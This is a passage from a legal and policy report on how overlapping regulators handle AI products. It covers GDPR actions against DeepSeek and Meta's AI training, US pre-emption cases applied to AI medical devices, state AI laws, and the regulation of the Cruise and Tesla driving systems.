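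The authority could have fined DeepSeek, but the commissioner, Meike Kamp, decided against it because she could not have enforced the fine in China, as The Edge Singapore (2025) reported. On 27 June she instead notified Apple and Google under Article 16 of the DSA, which lets anyone report illegal content to a platform. The platform must review the notice and decide what to do, but it does not have to agree with it.

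Both companies refused to block the app. The Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit announced in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, that it would challenge the refusals through the complaint systems that the DSA requires platforms to have. If that failed, the authority could take the matter to an out-of-court dispute body.

The authority considers this a pragmatic way to deal with serious privacy breaches. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* raises the concern that Apple and Google would become judges of complex GDPR disputes, and that an app might be treated as illegal in one country and acceptable in another because of non-binding notices. Such inconsistency already existed, since Italy had restricted DeepSeek while other countries had not. The role given to Apple and Google is the more serious problem, because the Berlin authority's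 notice had no more binding force under the DSA than one from a private citizen, even though the authority had formally concluded that the transfers were illegal.

A company with no office in the EU can therefore face many authorities at once, none of which can easily enforce its decision. If DeepSeek opened an office in Dublin, it would deal with a single lead authority, but that authority could enforce its orders much more easily.

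### Meta's AI training

Nobody disputed that the DPC was the lead authority for Meta. In June 2024 Meta announced plans to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, then paused them at the DPC's request. The DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. In the opinion, adopted in December, the EDPB accepted that a company's "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's lawful grounds, could justify AI training, but left authorities to judge each case on its facts.

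Meta then revised its plans and announced that training would start on 27 May 2025. The DPC collected comments from other authorities and recommended further changes. On 21 May it acknowledged Meta's "significant measures and improvements" and asked for a report by October, according to Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025). The DPC had chosen not to intervene but, despite that headline, had not adopted a formal decision approving the training. Without a draft decision under Article 60, the other authorities had nothing to object to formally.

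Hamburg's privacy authority, the HmbBfDI, disagreed about older posts, arguing that nobody who posted on Facebook in 2015 could have expected the post to train an AI model ten years later. According to its *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), Ireland's authority had at first seemed to agree but "surprisingly" changed its position a few days before training began, after minor concessions from Meta.

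The Hamburg DPA sent Meta a hearing letter, the first step towards an urgent measure under Article 66. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* that the measure could have stopped training on older posts in Germany for up to three months. The privacy campaign group noyb described this as an urgency procedure against both Meta and the DPC, but Hamburg had not yet ordered anything.

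### What the Cologne court took from Ireland

Meanwhile, a consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court heard the case on 22 May 2025, with Hamburg's commissioner as an expert, and rejected the application the next day.

The court applied the GDPR's test for legitimate interests itself, so the HmbBfDI's statement that the court adopted the Irish assessment is somewhat overstated. The court found that Meta had a genuine interest in training AI suited to regional customs, that no equally effective alternative was reliably available, and that users' interests did not outweigh Meta's. It gave weight to the posts already being public, to Meta's removal of some identifying details, and to users' ability to object or make their posts private.

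The court even agreed with Hamburg that people could not have expected this use of their older posts. It set the dividing line at 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to start. But unlike Hamburg, it considered the safeguards sufficient for older posts too.

The court weighed these interests first and then added that its view matched the DPC's, as Hamburg's commissioner had described it at the hearing. It also saw no reason, in urgent proceedings, to reject safeguards that had taken shape at European level over several months. So the court treated the DPC's position as support for its own conclusion, not as binding. That support probably mattered more than it would have in a full trial, because the court had only eleven days between the application and its judgment.

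Meta's training data would inevitably include sensitive information, such as details of people's health, some of it posted by others. The court held that the GDPR's ban on using such data would apply here only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove it. It acknowledged that this question might need a ruling from the CJEU, but it could not request one in urgent proceedings. The judgment is final, but the parties can still bring a full case, as heise's *Urgent decision* explained.

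Hamburg dropped its urgent procedure on 27 May, the day the training was due to start. It had consulted the other German authorities and wanted a uniform assessment across the EU. No rule required Hamburg to drop the procedure. The Cologne judgment did not decide whether Hamburg could use Article 66, and the DPC's statement was not a binding decision. Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, later told Computer Weekly that he still believed the training should stop and expected the CJEU to have the final word.

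In August a Dutch consumer organisation asked another German court, in Schleswig, for an injunction against Meta. The court refused, mainly because the training had already begun and the matter was no longer urgent enough. At the hearing it had indicated that it only partly agreed with the Cologne court's view of the GDPR, but it left that question for a full trial.

The HmbBfDI complained that these urgent cases had given the training an appearance of legitimacy, while the data of millions of users had irrevocably gone into the model. The Cologne court had accepted that deleting data from a trained model is difficult, though Meta promised to leave data out of future training if people later objected. A three-month halt would have delayed Meta's product, but Meta could have resumed training afterwards. Letting the training go ahead was much harder to reverse, which is a good argument for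 using Article 66 before training starts.

### One lead authority and its critics

A single lead authority spares companies from satisfying up to 27 national authorities that read the same law differently. People in every EU country also benefit from its orders, because the company must follow them throughout the EU. A lead authority can achieve a lot without imposing a fine. The DPC's intervention delayed Meta's training by almost a year. In 2024, the DPC went to the Irish High Court over X's use of public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop.

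The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does much of this work informally. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from its formal inquiries, in which the DPC tries to influence AI products before companies launch them. This can prevent harm that a fine would only punish years later. But other authorities can object under Article 60 only when the lead authority drafts a decision. If it gives advice instead, or takes years to investigate, they have to rely on requests for assistance and urgent measures.

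Critics therefore have a point that one slow authority can hold up the rest, but the ChatGPT case is weaker evidence for this than it looks. For more than fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI had no lead authority and any national authority could have decided on its own. None issued a final decision in that time, so enforcement was slow even without a lead authority.

Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from 2 April 2027, is meant to speed up GDPR enforcement. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases, and will have to share a summary of the key issues with the other authorities early on. The regulation keeps the lead-authority system and the EDPB's power to settle disputes.

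The deadlines should help where a lead authority has opened an investigation but made little progress. They probably wouldn't have helped Hamburg much in May 2025, because the DPC was advising Meta rather than preparing a decision, and Meta was days away from starting the training.

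## Does approval by a safety regulator protect an AI system from other authorities?

Ireland's privacy authority let Meta's AI training go ahead without formally approving it. Other regulators give formal approvals, often after years of work by the company, and the company would like that approval to bind other authorities too.

Approval by a safety regulator usually doesn't protect an AI system from other authorities. In the United States, an approval can block safety claims under state law if Congress has provided for this or if the company cannot obey both federal and state law. But about 96% of authorised AI medical devices reached the market by a route that rarely gives this protection. In the EU, one authority's approval does not generally stop another from applying a different law, although compliance with some laws counts as compliance with parts of the AI Act.

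### A minimum or a final balance

On one interpretation, approval means the regulator has found that the product meets a minimum standard, and states, courts and other regulators may require more.

The rival view is that an approval should be final because it strikes a balance between risks, and making a product safer in one way often makes it worse in another. Suppose the symptom checker tells everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance. It will miss few heart attacks but send many people with indigestion to hospital. If a regulator has weighed both harms and approved a threshold for recommending an ambulance, a court that hears only from a patient whose heart attack was missed may upset that balance.

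In US law, this disagreement comes up mostly in cases about pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find implied pre-emption if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. State law here includes the general duties that courts enforce when injured people sue. A jury that awards damages because a warning was too weak has in effect made its own safety finding, and pre-emption determines whether it may do so after a federal regulator has approved the product.

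### A pacemaker and a catheter

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from setting device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The manufacturer Medtronic relied on this clause in two Supreme Court cases, losing in 1996 and winning in 2008.

The US Supreme Court case *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) concerned a pacemaker that failed in 1990, after which Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery. Her doctor suspected a defect in the lead, which carries the signal to the heart. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let Medtronic sell the lead through the 510(k) process, which allows the sale of a new device if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to an older one. The FDA spent an average of 20 hours on such a review, compared with 1,200 hours for full premarket approval. When the FDA cleared the lead, it emphasised that it was not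 endorsing the lead's safety.

The Court allowed Lohr to sue under Florida law. The FDA had only compared the lead with products sold before the 1976 law took effect and had not required any particular design. A Florida jury could therefore find the design dangerous without contradicting a federal requirement. Medtronic also had to follow federal rules on manufacturing and labelling, but these applied to almost all devices and involved no judgment about this one.

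In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court reached the opposite result because the device, a balloon catheter that ruptured in Charles Riegel's artery, had full premarket approval. The FDA grants this only after finding reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. The manufacturer then needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing or label that would affect safety. The Court held that New York law could not require a safer catheter than the one the FDA had reviewed and obliged Medtronic to make.

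The Supreme Court's majority openly defended treating approval as the final judgment on a device's benefits and risks. The FDA weighs the lives a device may save against the harm it may do, it reasoned, whereas a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design" because the patients who benefited are not in court. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but objected that this policy argument was the Court's own and that nothing showed Congress had adopted it. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to displace state approval systems for devices, such as California's, without taking compensation away from injured patients. The two justices made a good case about the history, but the clause covers "any requirement", and the majority found that wording sufficient.

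Even after full approval, people can still bring state-law claims that a company broke the FDA's own rules, because state law then requires nothing beyond those rules. This exception could matter a lot for AI, which companies update often. If a company retrained an approved symptom checker without the required permission, and the new version missed a heart attack, the patient could argue that the company was no longer selling the product the FDA had approved.

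### A drug and a weedkiller

Congress wrote no such clause for prescription drugs, so the manufacturer of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan had to rely on implied pre-emption in the Supreme Court case *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine had lost her forearm to gangrene after receiving the drug by a risky injection method. A Vermont jury found the label's warning inadequate, although the FDA had approved its exact text.

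Wyeth argued that it could not have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law. But an FDA regulation allowed it to add a stronger warning first and ask for approval afterwards. The Court would have accepted Wyeth's argument only if there had been "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change. There was none, and the lower courts had found that the FDA had given the difference between injection methods no more than passing attention. Wyeth had more reason to look into it, because the evidence included at least 20 earlier amputations.

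Wyeth also argued that juries should not second-guess how the FDA's experts balance a drug's risks and benefits. The Court replied that a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times. It added that the FDA has limited resources to monitor thousands of drugs and that lawsuits can uncover risks it has missed. This is probably the best argument for treating approval as a minimum, because a regulator can only weigh the risks it knows about. The Vermont Supreme Court had described the federal labelling rules as "a floor, not a ceiling" for the states.

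The Supreme Court took the final-balance view again in June 2026, in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell claimed that the weedkiller Roundup had caused his cancer, and a Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient was not likely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning. The pesticide statute's pre-emption clause is nearly identical to the one for medical devices, and the Court called *Riegel* "dispositive". It ruled against Durnell by seven votes to two because Monsanto had to use the approved label until the EPA approved or required a change.

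According to the law firm Dechert's summary, dissenting Justices Jackson and Gorsuch thought Missouri demanded nothing new, because federal law already forbids labels that lack necessary warnings. The majority thought this comparison too general, since the EPA had applied that standard to this risk and decided that no warning was needed. The dissenters also believed that Monsanto could have added the warning without asking the EPA first, which would put it in much the same position as Wyeth.

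The protection covers only what the regulator examined. The EPA does not check whether a pesticide works, so in an earlier case the Court allowed claims that a label overstated a pesticide's effectiveness. The pesticide statute also lets states ban a pesticide but not require a different warning on its label. This distinction makes some sense because a company can obey a ban by not selling in that state, but it cannot print both labels. A state ban on a device with premarket approval would be harder to defend because the device clause covers any safety requirement.

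### Two federal laws and a bottle of juice

Pre-emption does not apply between two federal laws, because neither outranks the other. Coca-Cola sold a juice whose label prominently displayed the words "pomegranate" and "blueberry", although the juice was only 0.3% pomegranate and 0.2% blueberry, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co* (2014). POM Wonderful, which sold a competing juice, sued under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets companies sue over misleading product descriptions. Coca-Cola replied that the FDA already regulated juice labels.

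The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for POM. According to Willamette Law Online's summary, *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co* (2014), the Court found that the two statutes complement each other and that neither has a provision excluding the other. The law firm McDermott adds that the Court saw no sign that Congress meant to prevent private lawsuits under other federal statutes when it left the enforcement of food law to the government.

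Rules on a subject therefore protect a company less than a regulator's decision about its own product does. According to Mondaq's *High Court Says Federal Food Drug and Cosmetic Act No Bar to*, the Court distinguished POM's case from lawsuits that undermine an actual FDA judgment. The Court did not decide what happens if the FDA has expressly found a label honest and a competitor can plausibly show that it still deceives people.

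### What this means for AI medical devices

The FDA publishes a list of authorised devices that use AI, though it cautions that the list is not comprehensive. The early September 2026 version had 1,614 entries. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, a software vendor's analysis, breaks them down by route:

| Route | AI devices | What the FDA decides | Does it block state safety claims? |
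|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 (96.2%) | The device is substantially equivalent to an older one | Usually not, under *Lohr* |
| De Novo | 40 (2.5%) | A new type of device with low or moderate risk is safe enough under set controls | The Supreme Court has not decided |
| Premarket approval | 21 (1.3%) | There is a reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective | Yes, under *Riegel*, if the state demands something different or additional |

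Only about one in 77 listed AI devices clearly has the kind of approval that protected Medtronic in *Riegel*. The proportions have hardly changed over time. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a study in which 1,376 of the 1,430 devices authorised up to the end of 2025, also 96%, had 510(k) clearance.

A manufacturer could object that clearance means more today than it did for a pacemaker lead in 1982. The FDA stated that the 950 devices then on its list of AI-enabled devices had undergone a "focused review" of their overall safety and effectiveness, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. But in *Riegel* the Court described clearance as a way to qualify for an exemption from full review. The manufacturer would have a better argument if the FDA had set a specific requirement for that type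 of device, such as a particular warning. The FDA's regulation recognises that such requirements can pre-empt state law, but they would protect the company only on the point they cover.

Suppose the symptom checker has 510(k) clearance and misses a Florida patient's heart attack. The patient can probably sue over its design and warnings, and the company can use the clearance only as evidence that it acted responsibly. If the symptom checker had premarket approval instead, the company could have most of the case dismissed, unless it had departed from what the FDA approved.

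### A consumer-protection case against a health AI company

State attorneys general can also act before anyone is injured. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarised patients' conditions for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated under the state's deceptive trade practices law and concluded that such figures were probably inaccurate. In a settlement announced in September 2024, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculated its figures and to warn customers about potentially harmful uses.

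The settlement did not depend on any FDA finding. If a similar tool had 510(k) clearance, *Lohr* suggests that Texas could bring the same case. If it had premarket approval, the outcome would depend on which statement Texas challenged. If the FDA had reviewed the error rate and approved it as part of the label, a state order to change it would probably fail under *Riegel* and *Durnell*. An order to change a figure the company had made up for its website would not contradict the FDA's judgment.

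An FDA regulation also exempts rules on unfair trade practices from pre-emption if the rules are not limited to devices. But in *Riegel*, the Court found the FDA's explanation of this exemption unconvincing and left the exemption's exact meaning open, so Texas couldn't be sure of winning on that basis.

Pre-emption would not apply to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law and divides that work with the FDA by agreement. Under the reasoning in *POM Wonderful*, the FTC could challenge misleading claims about an AI device even though the FDA regulates the device. Its case would be weaker if the FDA had already approved the exact wording the FTC challenged.

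### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

No federal statute or order in force in early December 2026 displaces state AI laws in general. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order does not itself invalidate any state law, so the task force has to persuade a court to do so.

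The order also required the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive practices could override state laws that make companies alter the truthful outputs of AI models. The FTC published a proposed policy statement in July. Suppose a state requires the company to adjust the hiring assistant's rankings so that they disadvantage no group. In the FTC's view, the adjusted rankings may deceive users who expect unadjusted ones, and federal law would then override the state law where the two conflict.

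Two civil-liberties groups, EPIC (2026) and EFF (2026), replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt these state laws. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the statement pre-empts nothing and that courts may or may not adopt its theory. States can answer the theory reasonably well with *Wyeth*, in which the Court called impossibility "a demanding defense". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) describes the FTC's concern as outputs that companies distort towards undisclosed objectives. So if the company can adjust its rankings and disclose this to users, it can probably obey both laws.

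No court has tested the theory on Colorado's AI Act, the law that the executive order singled out. The company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 before any court ruled.

Congress could settle this by statute. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their bill, H.R. 9925, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law and rules for those who deploy or use AI.

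In November Trahan called for a version that would let more protective state laws stand, making the federal rules a minimum. Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, if federal law let a company fix a dangerous flaw before announcing it, and a state required an announcement within a day, the state law would warn users sooner but might also alert attackers.

Older statutes with pre-emption clauses for particular products, such as medical devices and motor vehicles, still apply when the product contains AI.

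### An approved price and a competition fine

In the EU, a company cannot usually defend itself against one authority by pointing to another's approval. The leading case is *Deutsche Telekom* (C-280/08 P), which the CJEU decided on 14 October 2010. Deutsche Telekom owned most of Germany's local telephone lines and rented them to rivals at wholesale prices that the German telecoms regulator had approved. The regulator also capped the prices Deutsche Telekom charged its own customers. In 2003, the European Commission fined the company €12.6 million because it found that the gap between the two prices was too small for equally efficient rivals to compete.

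Deutsche Telekom argued that it had relied on the regulator, which had considered this problem and had not objected. The CJEU upheld the fine. Competition law does not apply when national law requires the conduct or leaves a company no room to compete. But Deutsche Telekom could have narrowed the squeeze by raising its retail prices within the regulator's limits, so it was still responsible. The Court also held that the German regulator's decisions could not bind the Commission when it applied EU competition law. However, the Commission had reduced the fine by 10% because of the regulator's involvement.

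This reasoning resembles that of the US cases. Wyeth and Deutsche Telekom lost because they could have avoided the harm without breaking the regulator's rules, while Medtronic and Monsanto could sell only what the regulator had approved. The symptom checker's European certificate allows the company to sell the product but does not require any particular price or contract terms, so it would be no defence if the company used its prices or terms to shut out rivals.

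*Deutsche Telekom* is also compatible with the rule in *Meta* that a competition authority cannot depart from a privacy authority's decision on the GDPR. The Commission only had to answer a separate question under competition law, which *Meta* allows. It did not need to find that the German regulator had misapplied telecoms law.

### When compliance with one EU law counts under another

EU legislators can make compliance count across laws by writing an express rule, as they did for the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. A high-risk system is deemed to meet it under three conditions, which refer to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products:

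- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet them as well.
- The manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act requires.

The third condition requires the company behind the hiring assistant to guard against both ordinary software attacks and attacks specific to AI, such as someone planting false examples in the training data. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so an authority could still find the assistant inaccurate. The rule does not apply to the symptom checker, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

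A market surveillance authority could still investigate whether the assistant met the three conditions. If the assistant's security was too weak under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company could not rely on the rule.

The AI Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows official European standards, to the extent that those standards cover the requirement. A certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can have a similar effect. These presumptions spare companies from proving every point from scratch, but an authority can still act against a system that followed the standard, because Article 79 lists flaws in a standard among the possible reasons for a national ban.

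### Regulators' decisions in product liability

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes safety rules and regulators' interventions relevant in compensation cases. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. The Directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data. Someone who lost only a job opportunity because of the hiring assistant would have to claim under another law.

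A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider the relevant safety requirements and any recall or other safety intervention by an authority. Under the Directive's explanatory text, an intervention does not by itself create a presumption that the product is defective. If the Dutch medical-device authority recalled the symptom checker, a patient in Rotterdam could use the recall as evidence, but the company could reply that the authority had acted out of caution.

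If a patient shows that a symptom checker violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume that the checker was defective unless the company proves otherwise. For a checker that mistook a heart attack for indigestion, breaching an accuracy requirement would probably qualify, but omitting an address from the packaging would not, because that rule isn't meant to prevent missed heart attacks.

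A company that followed all the rules does not get a matching presumption in its favour. The court considers its compliance along with everything else, including how the system may have changed by learning after the sale. The company has a full defence only if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. A certificate that merely allowed the company to sell the symptom checker would not meet that test.

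## Who has had the last word on driverless and driver-assistance systems?

In the United States, no authority has had the last word on a whole driving system. The federal regulator can force a recall and a state can take the cars off its roads, and neither has to accept the other's conclusion. In the EU, one country's approval normally binds all the others. The Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised self-driving software under an exception, so other countries have been free to accept or refuse that approval until the EU decides.

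### Federal vehicles and state drivers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle safety regulator, sets standards for vehicle design and performance, investigates defects and can order recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic law. Driving software blurs this division because it is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job. If a robotaxi runs a red light, NHTSA can treat the fault as a defect and the state can treat it as bad driving.

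Carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and they do not usually need NHTSA's approval before selling them. The agency tests some vehicles and investigates problems later. Electrek (2026) points out that Tesla can therefore release new driving software in the United States without asking a regulator first. NHTSA does decide in advance when a maker wants an exemption from a standard, as it did in 2020 for a small delivery robot without mirrors.

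States therefore rarely have a federal approval of driving software to follow or contradict. A robotaxi company cannot use the argument that Medtronic won with in *Riegel*, where a federal regulator had already weighed the risks of the specific product. Federal vehicle standards pre-empt different state standards, but only on aspects of performance that a federal standard covers.

California divides its share of the regulation between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test driverless cars or put them into regular use on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers in them. In August 2023, the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that robotaxis were getting in the way of fire crews, but the city had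 no power to refuse permission.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, met the DMV and NHTSA the next day. Some of its staff already knew about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, later found that staff had meant to rely on a video of the crash to show what had happened. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV said it had seen footage only up to the first stop. It learned of the dragging from another government agency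 and received the full video on 13 October.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for regular driverless use, with immediate effect. It found that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, either of which could have been true without the other.

The other authorities acted on different grounds:

| Authority | What it did | Basis |
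|---|---|---|
| DMV | Suspended the driverless permits in October 2023 | Its own findings on safety and honesty |
| CPUC | Suspended driverless passenger service on the same day | The DMV's suspension, since a company needs the DMV's permit to hold the CPUC's |
| CPUC | Opened a case in December 2023, which Cruise settled for $112,500 in June 2024 | Cruise's failure to tell the CPUC about the dragging for more than two weeks |
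| NHTSA | Received a recall of 950 vehicles in November 2023 | Cruise's own decision that its software had a defect |
| NHTSA | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 | Crash reports to NHTSA that left out the dragging |
| Department of Justice | Obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 | Cruise's admission that it had filed a false report with NHTSA |

Only the CPUC's first step depended on another authority's decision, and the CPUC did not have to judge whether the DMV was right. Its rules made the DMV's permit a condition of its own, so when the DMV's permit was suspended, the CPUC's was too. This is a simple and fast way to give one regulator's safety finding effect elsewhere, but a mistaken suspension by the DMV would also have stopped the passenger service until the DMV or a court corrected it.

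The DMV acted eight days after NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, without waiting for NHTSA to reach a conclusion. The recall then changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision, but this did not restore Cruise's California permits. NHTSA had no power to restore them, and fixing the defect did not resolve the DMV's finding about honesty.

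The authorities were less independent than the table suggests, because they all relied on Cruise for the video and the first account of the crash. A conversation between agencies alerted the DMV that this account was incomplete. If the agencies had shared less information, each might have repeated the same account, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

### Tesla's software and Tesla's advertising

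Tesla sells driver-assistance features that steer, brake and accelerate while a human driver stays responsible. NHTSA opened an investigation into one of them, Autopilot, in August 2021, after Teslas using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency came to suspect that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

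NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It immediately opened another to check whether the update had worked. So a recall doesn't mean the regulator has cleared the system either, even when the regulator pressed for the recall.

Federal regulators have also scrutinized Full Self-Driving, a more advanced feature. Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because the software could break traffic rules, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that the feature had run red lights and driven into the wrong lane.

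In July 2022 the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and with claims that overstated what its cars could do. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge agreed and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV adopted the finding that December but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing before any suspension. In February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licences and that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

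The federal and state cases could have ended in opposite ways without contradiction. NHTSA has to decide whether a car has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, while the DMV had to decide whether the advertising was misleading. The DMV could object to the name of a very safe driver-assistance system if customers thought it meant the car needed no driver, and NHTSA could find a defect in an accurately named system that failed to detect fire engines.

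But the facts overlap, since people who misunderstand a feature are more likely to misuse it. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it observed that the name could lead drivers to trust the feature too much, but it did not order Tesla to change the name. That observation supported the DMV's case without deciding it, and the DMV could still have found the name harmless.

Tesla also argued that the DMV had in effect approved its branding by looking into it years earlier and taking no action. The argument did not prevent the ruling. It resembles Deutsche Telekom's claim that its regulator had considered the problem and not objected, but it is weaker because the German regulator had at least approved some of the company's prices.

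### One approval for 27 countries

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, which is official confirmation that a design meets the rules, before it can sell a vehicle. One country's approval authority can grant it, and under Article 6(5) of Regulation 2018/858 the other member states may not prohibit or restrict vehicles that comply. The approval is a binding finding in the company's favour, which the AI Act's presumption between market surveillance authorities never provides.

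The consolidated text of the regulation from the European Union gives other countries two ways to resist. Suppose the Netherlands approves a car whose automatic brakes respond too slowly to cyclists:

- A German market surveillance authority can test the car and order the maker to correct it. If the maker does not, or if the risk is urgent, Germany can restrict the car on its own market. Other countries and the Commission then have one month to object, compared with three for most breaches of the AI Act. If nobody objects, all countries must take similar measures.
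- The German approval authority can find that the approval itself breaks the rules and refuse to recognise it. If the Dutch authority agrees within a month, it must withdraw the approval. If it objects, the Commission consults the countries involved and decides whether the refusal was justified.

The Commission can also run its own tests on cars already on sale. If it hires an outside testing organisation, it must not use the one that ran the original approval tests.

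A German authority that disagrees therefore has to show that the car or the approval breaks the rules, or that the car presents a serious risk. It cannot refuse the car merely because it would have weighed the risks and benefits differently. This limit makes sense when the rules are detailed and every authority tests against the same ones, but it is harder to justify for a technology the rules did not foresee.

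### Approval for technology that does not fit the rules

Tesla's system is an example. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) describes "end-to-end" driving software as one large machine-learning model that turns sensor data into the signals that control the car. Such software may not meet every requirement of UN Regulation 171, the international rules on driver assistance. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, says current law does not fully fit a system that works as a whole rather than as separate functions. Tesla's system also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel outside motorways, and can adapt its speed to other traffic when it is unsure of the limit.

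Article 39 of the regulation allows an exemption for such cases. The maker has to explain why its technology is incompatible with the existing rules, describe its safety and environmental effects, and present test results. These must prove that it is at least as safe and clean as the rules would require. The procedure then has several stages:

1. A national approval authority assesses the evidence and may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
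2. It sends the file to the Commission and the other member states.
3. Authorities in other countries may accept the provisional approval for their own territory. They have to inform the first authority in writing, but they have no duty to accept and no deadline.
4. The Commission decides whether to authorise an approval for the whole EU, after a vote by the member states.
5. If the Commission authorises it, the approval lasts at least 36 months, possibly with restrictions such as a maximum number of vehicles. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

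The first authority's finding is therefore binding in its own country, and other countries may choose to accept it. The Commission then decides whether the finding becomes binding everywhere or ceases to apply.

Ford used this route before Tesla. Its BlueCruise system has an Article 39 approval for hands-off driving on motorways, according to the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

### What the Dutch authority decided

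The RDW granted Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) a provisional approval on 10 April 2026. The assessment took more than 18 months, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs on test tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe by cars with the system, and compared Tesla's data on those cars with data from recent Teslas without it. Its own experts checked how Tesla had collected and analysed the data.

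The RDW concluded that strict and continuous monitoring of the driver makes the system at least as safe as other driver-assistance systems. That is a narrower finding than that the system drives more safely than a person. The approval does not make the car self-driving, and Electrek notes that the driver keeps full legal responsibility.

The RDW requires Tesla to report every month instead of every year. It says nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands after the approval "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging, but fatal crashes are rare enough that ordinary drivers could cover the same distance without one. The RDW also did not define "relevant incidents".

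Other authorities could not simply use American findings to check this conclusion. The RDW stressed that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, argued that US findings are still directly relevant to the risk that drivers come to rely on the system too much over weeks or months. It asked the Commission to make sure that the RDW had taken them into account.

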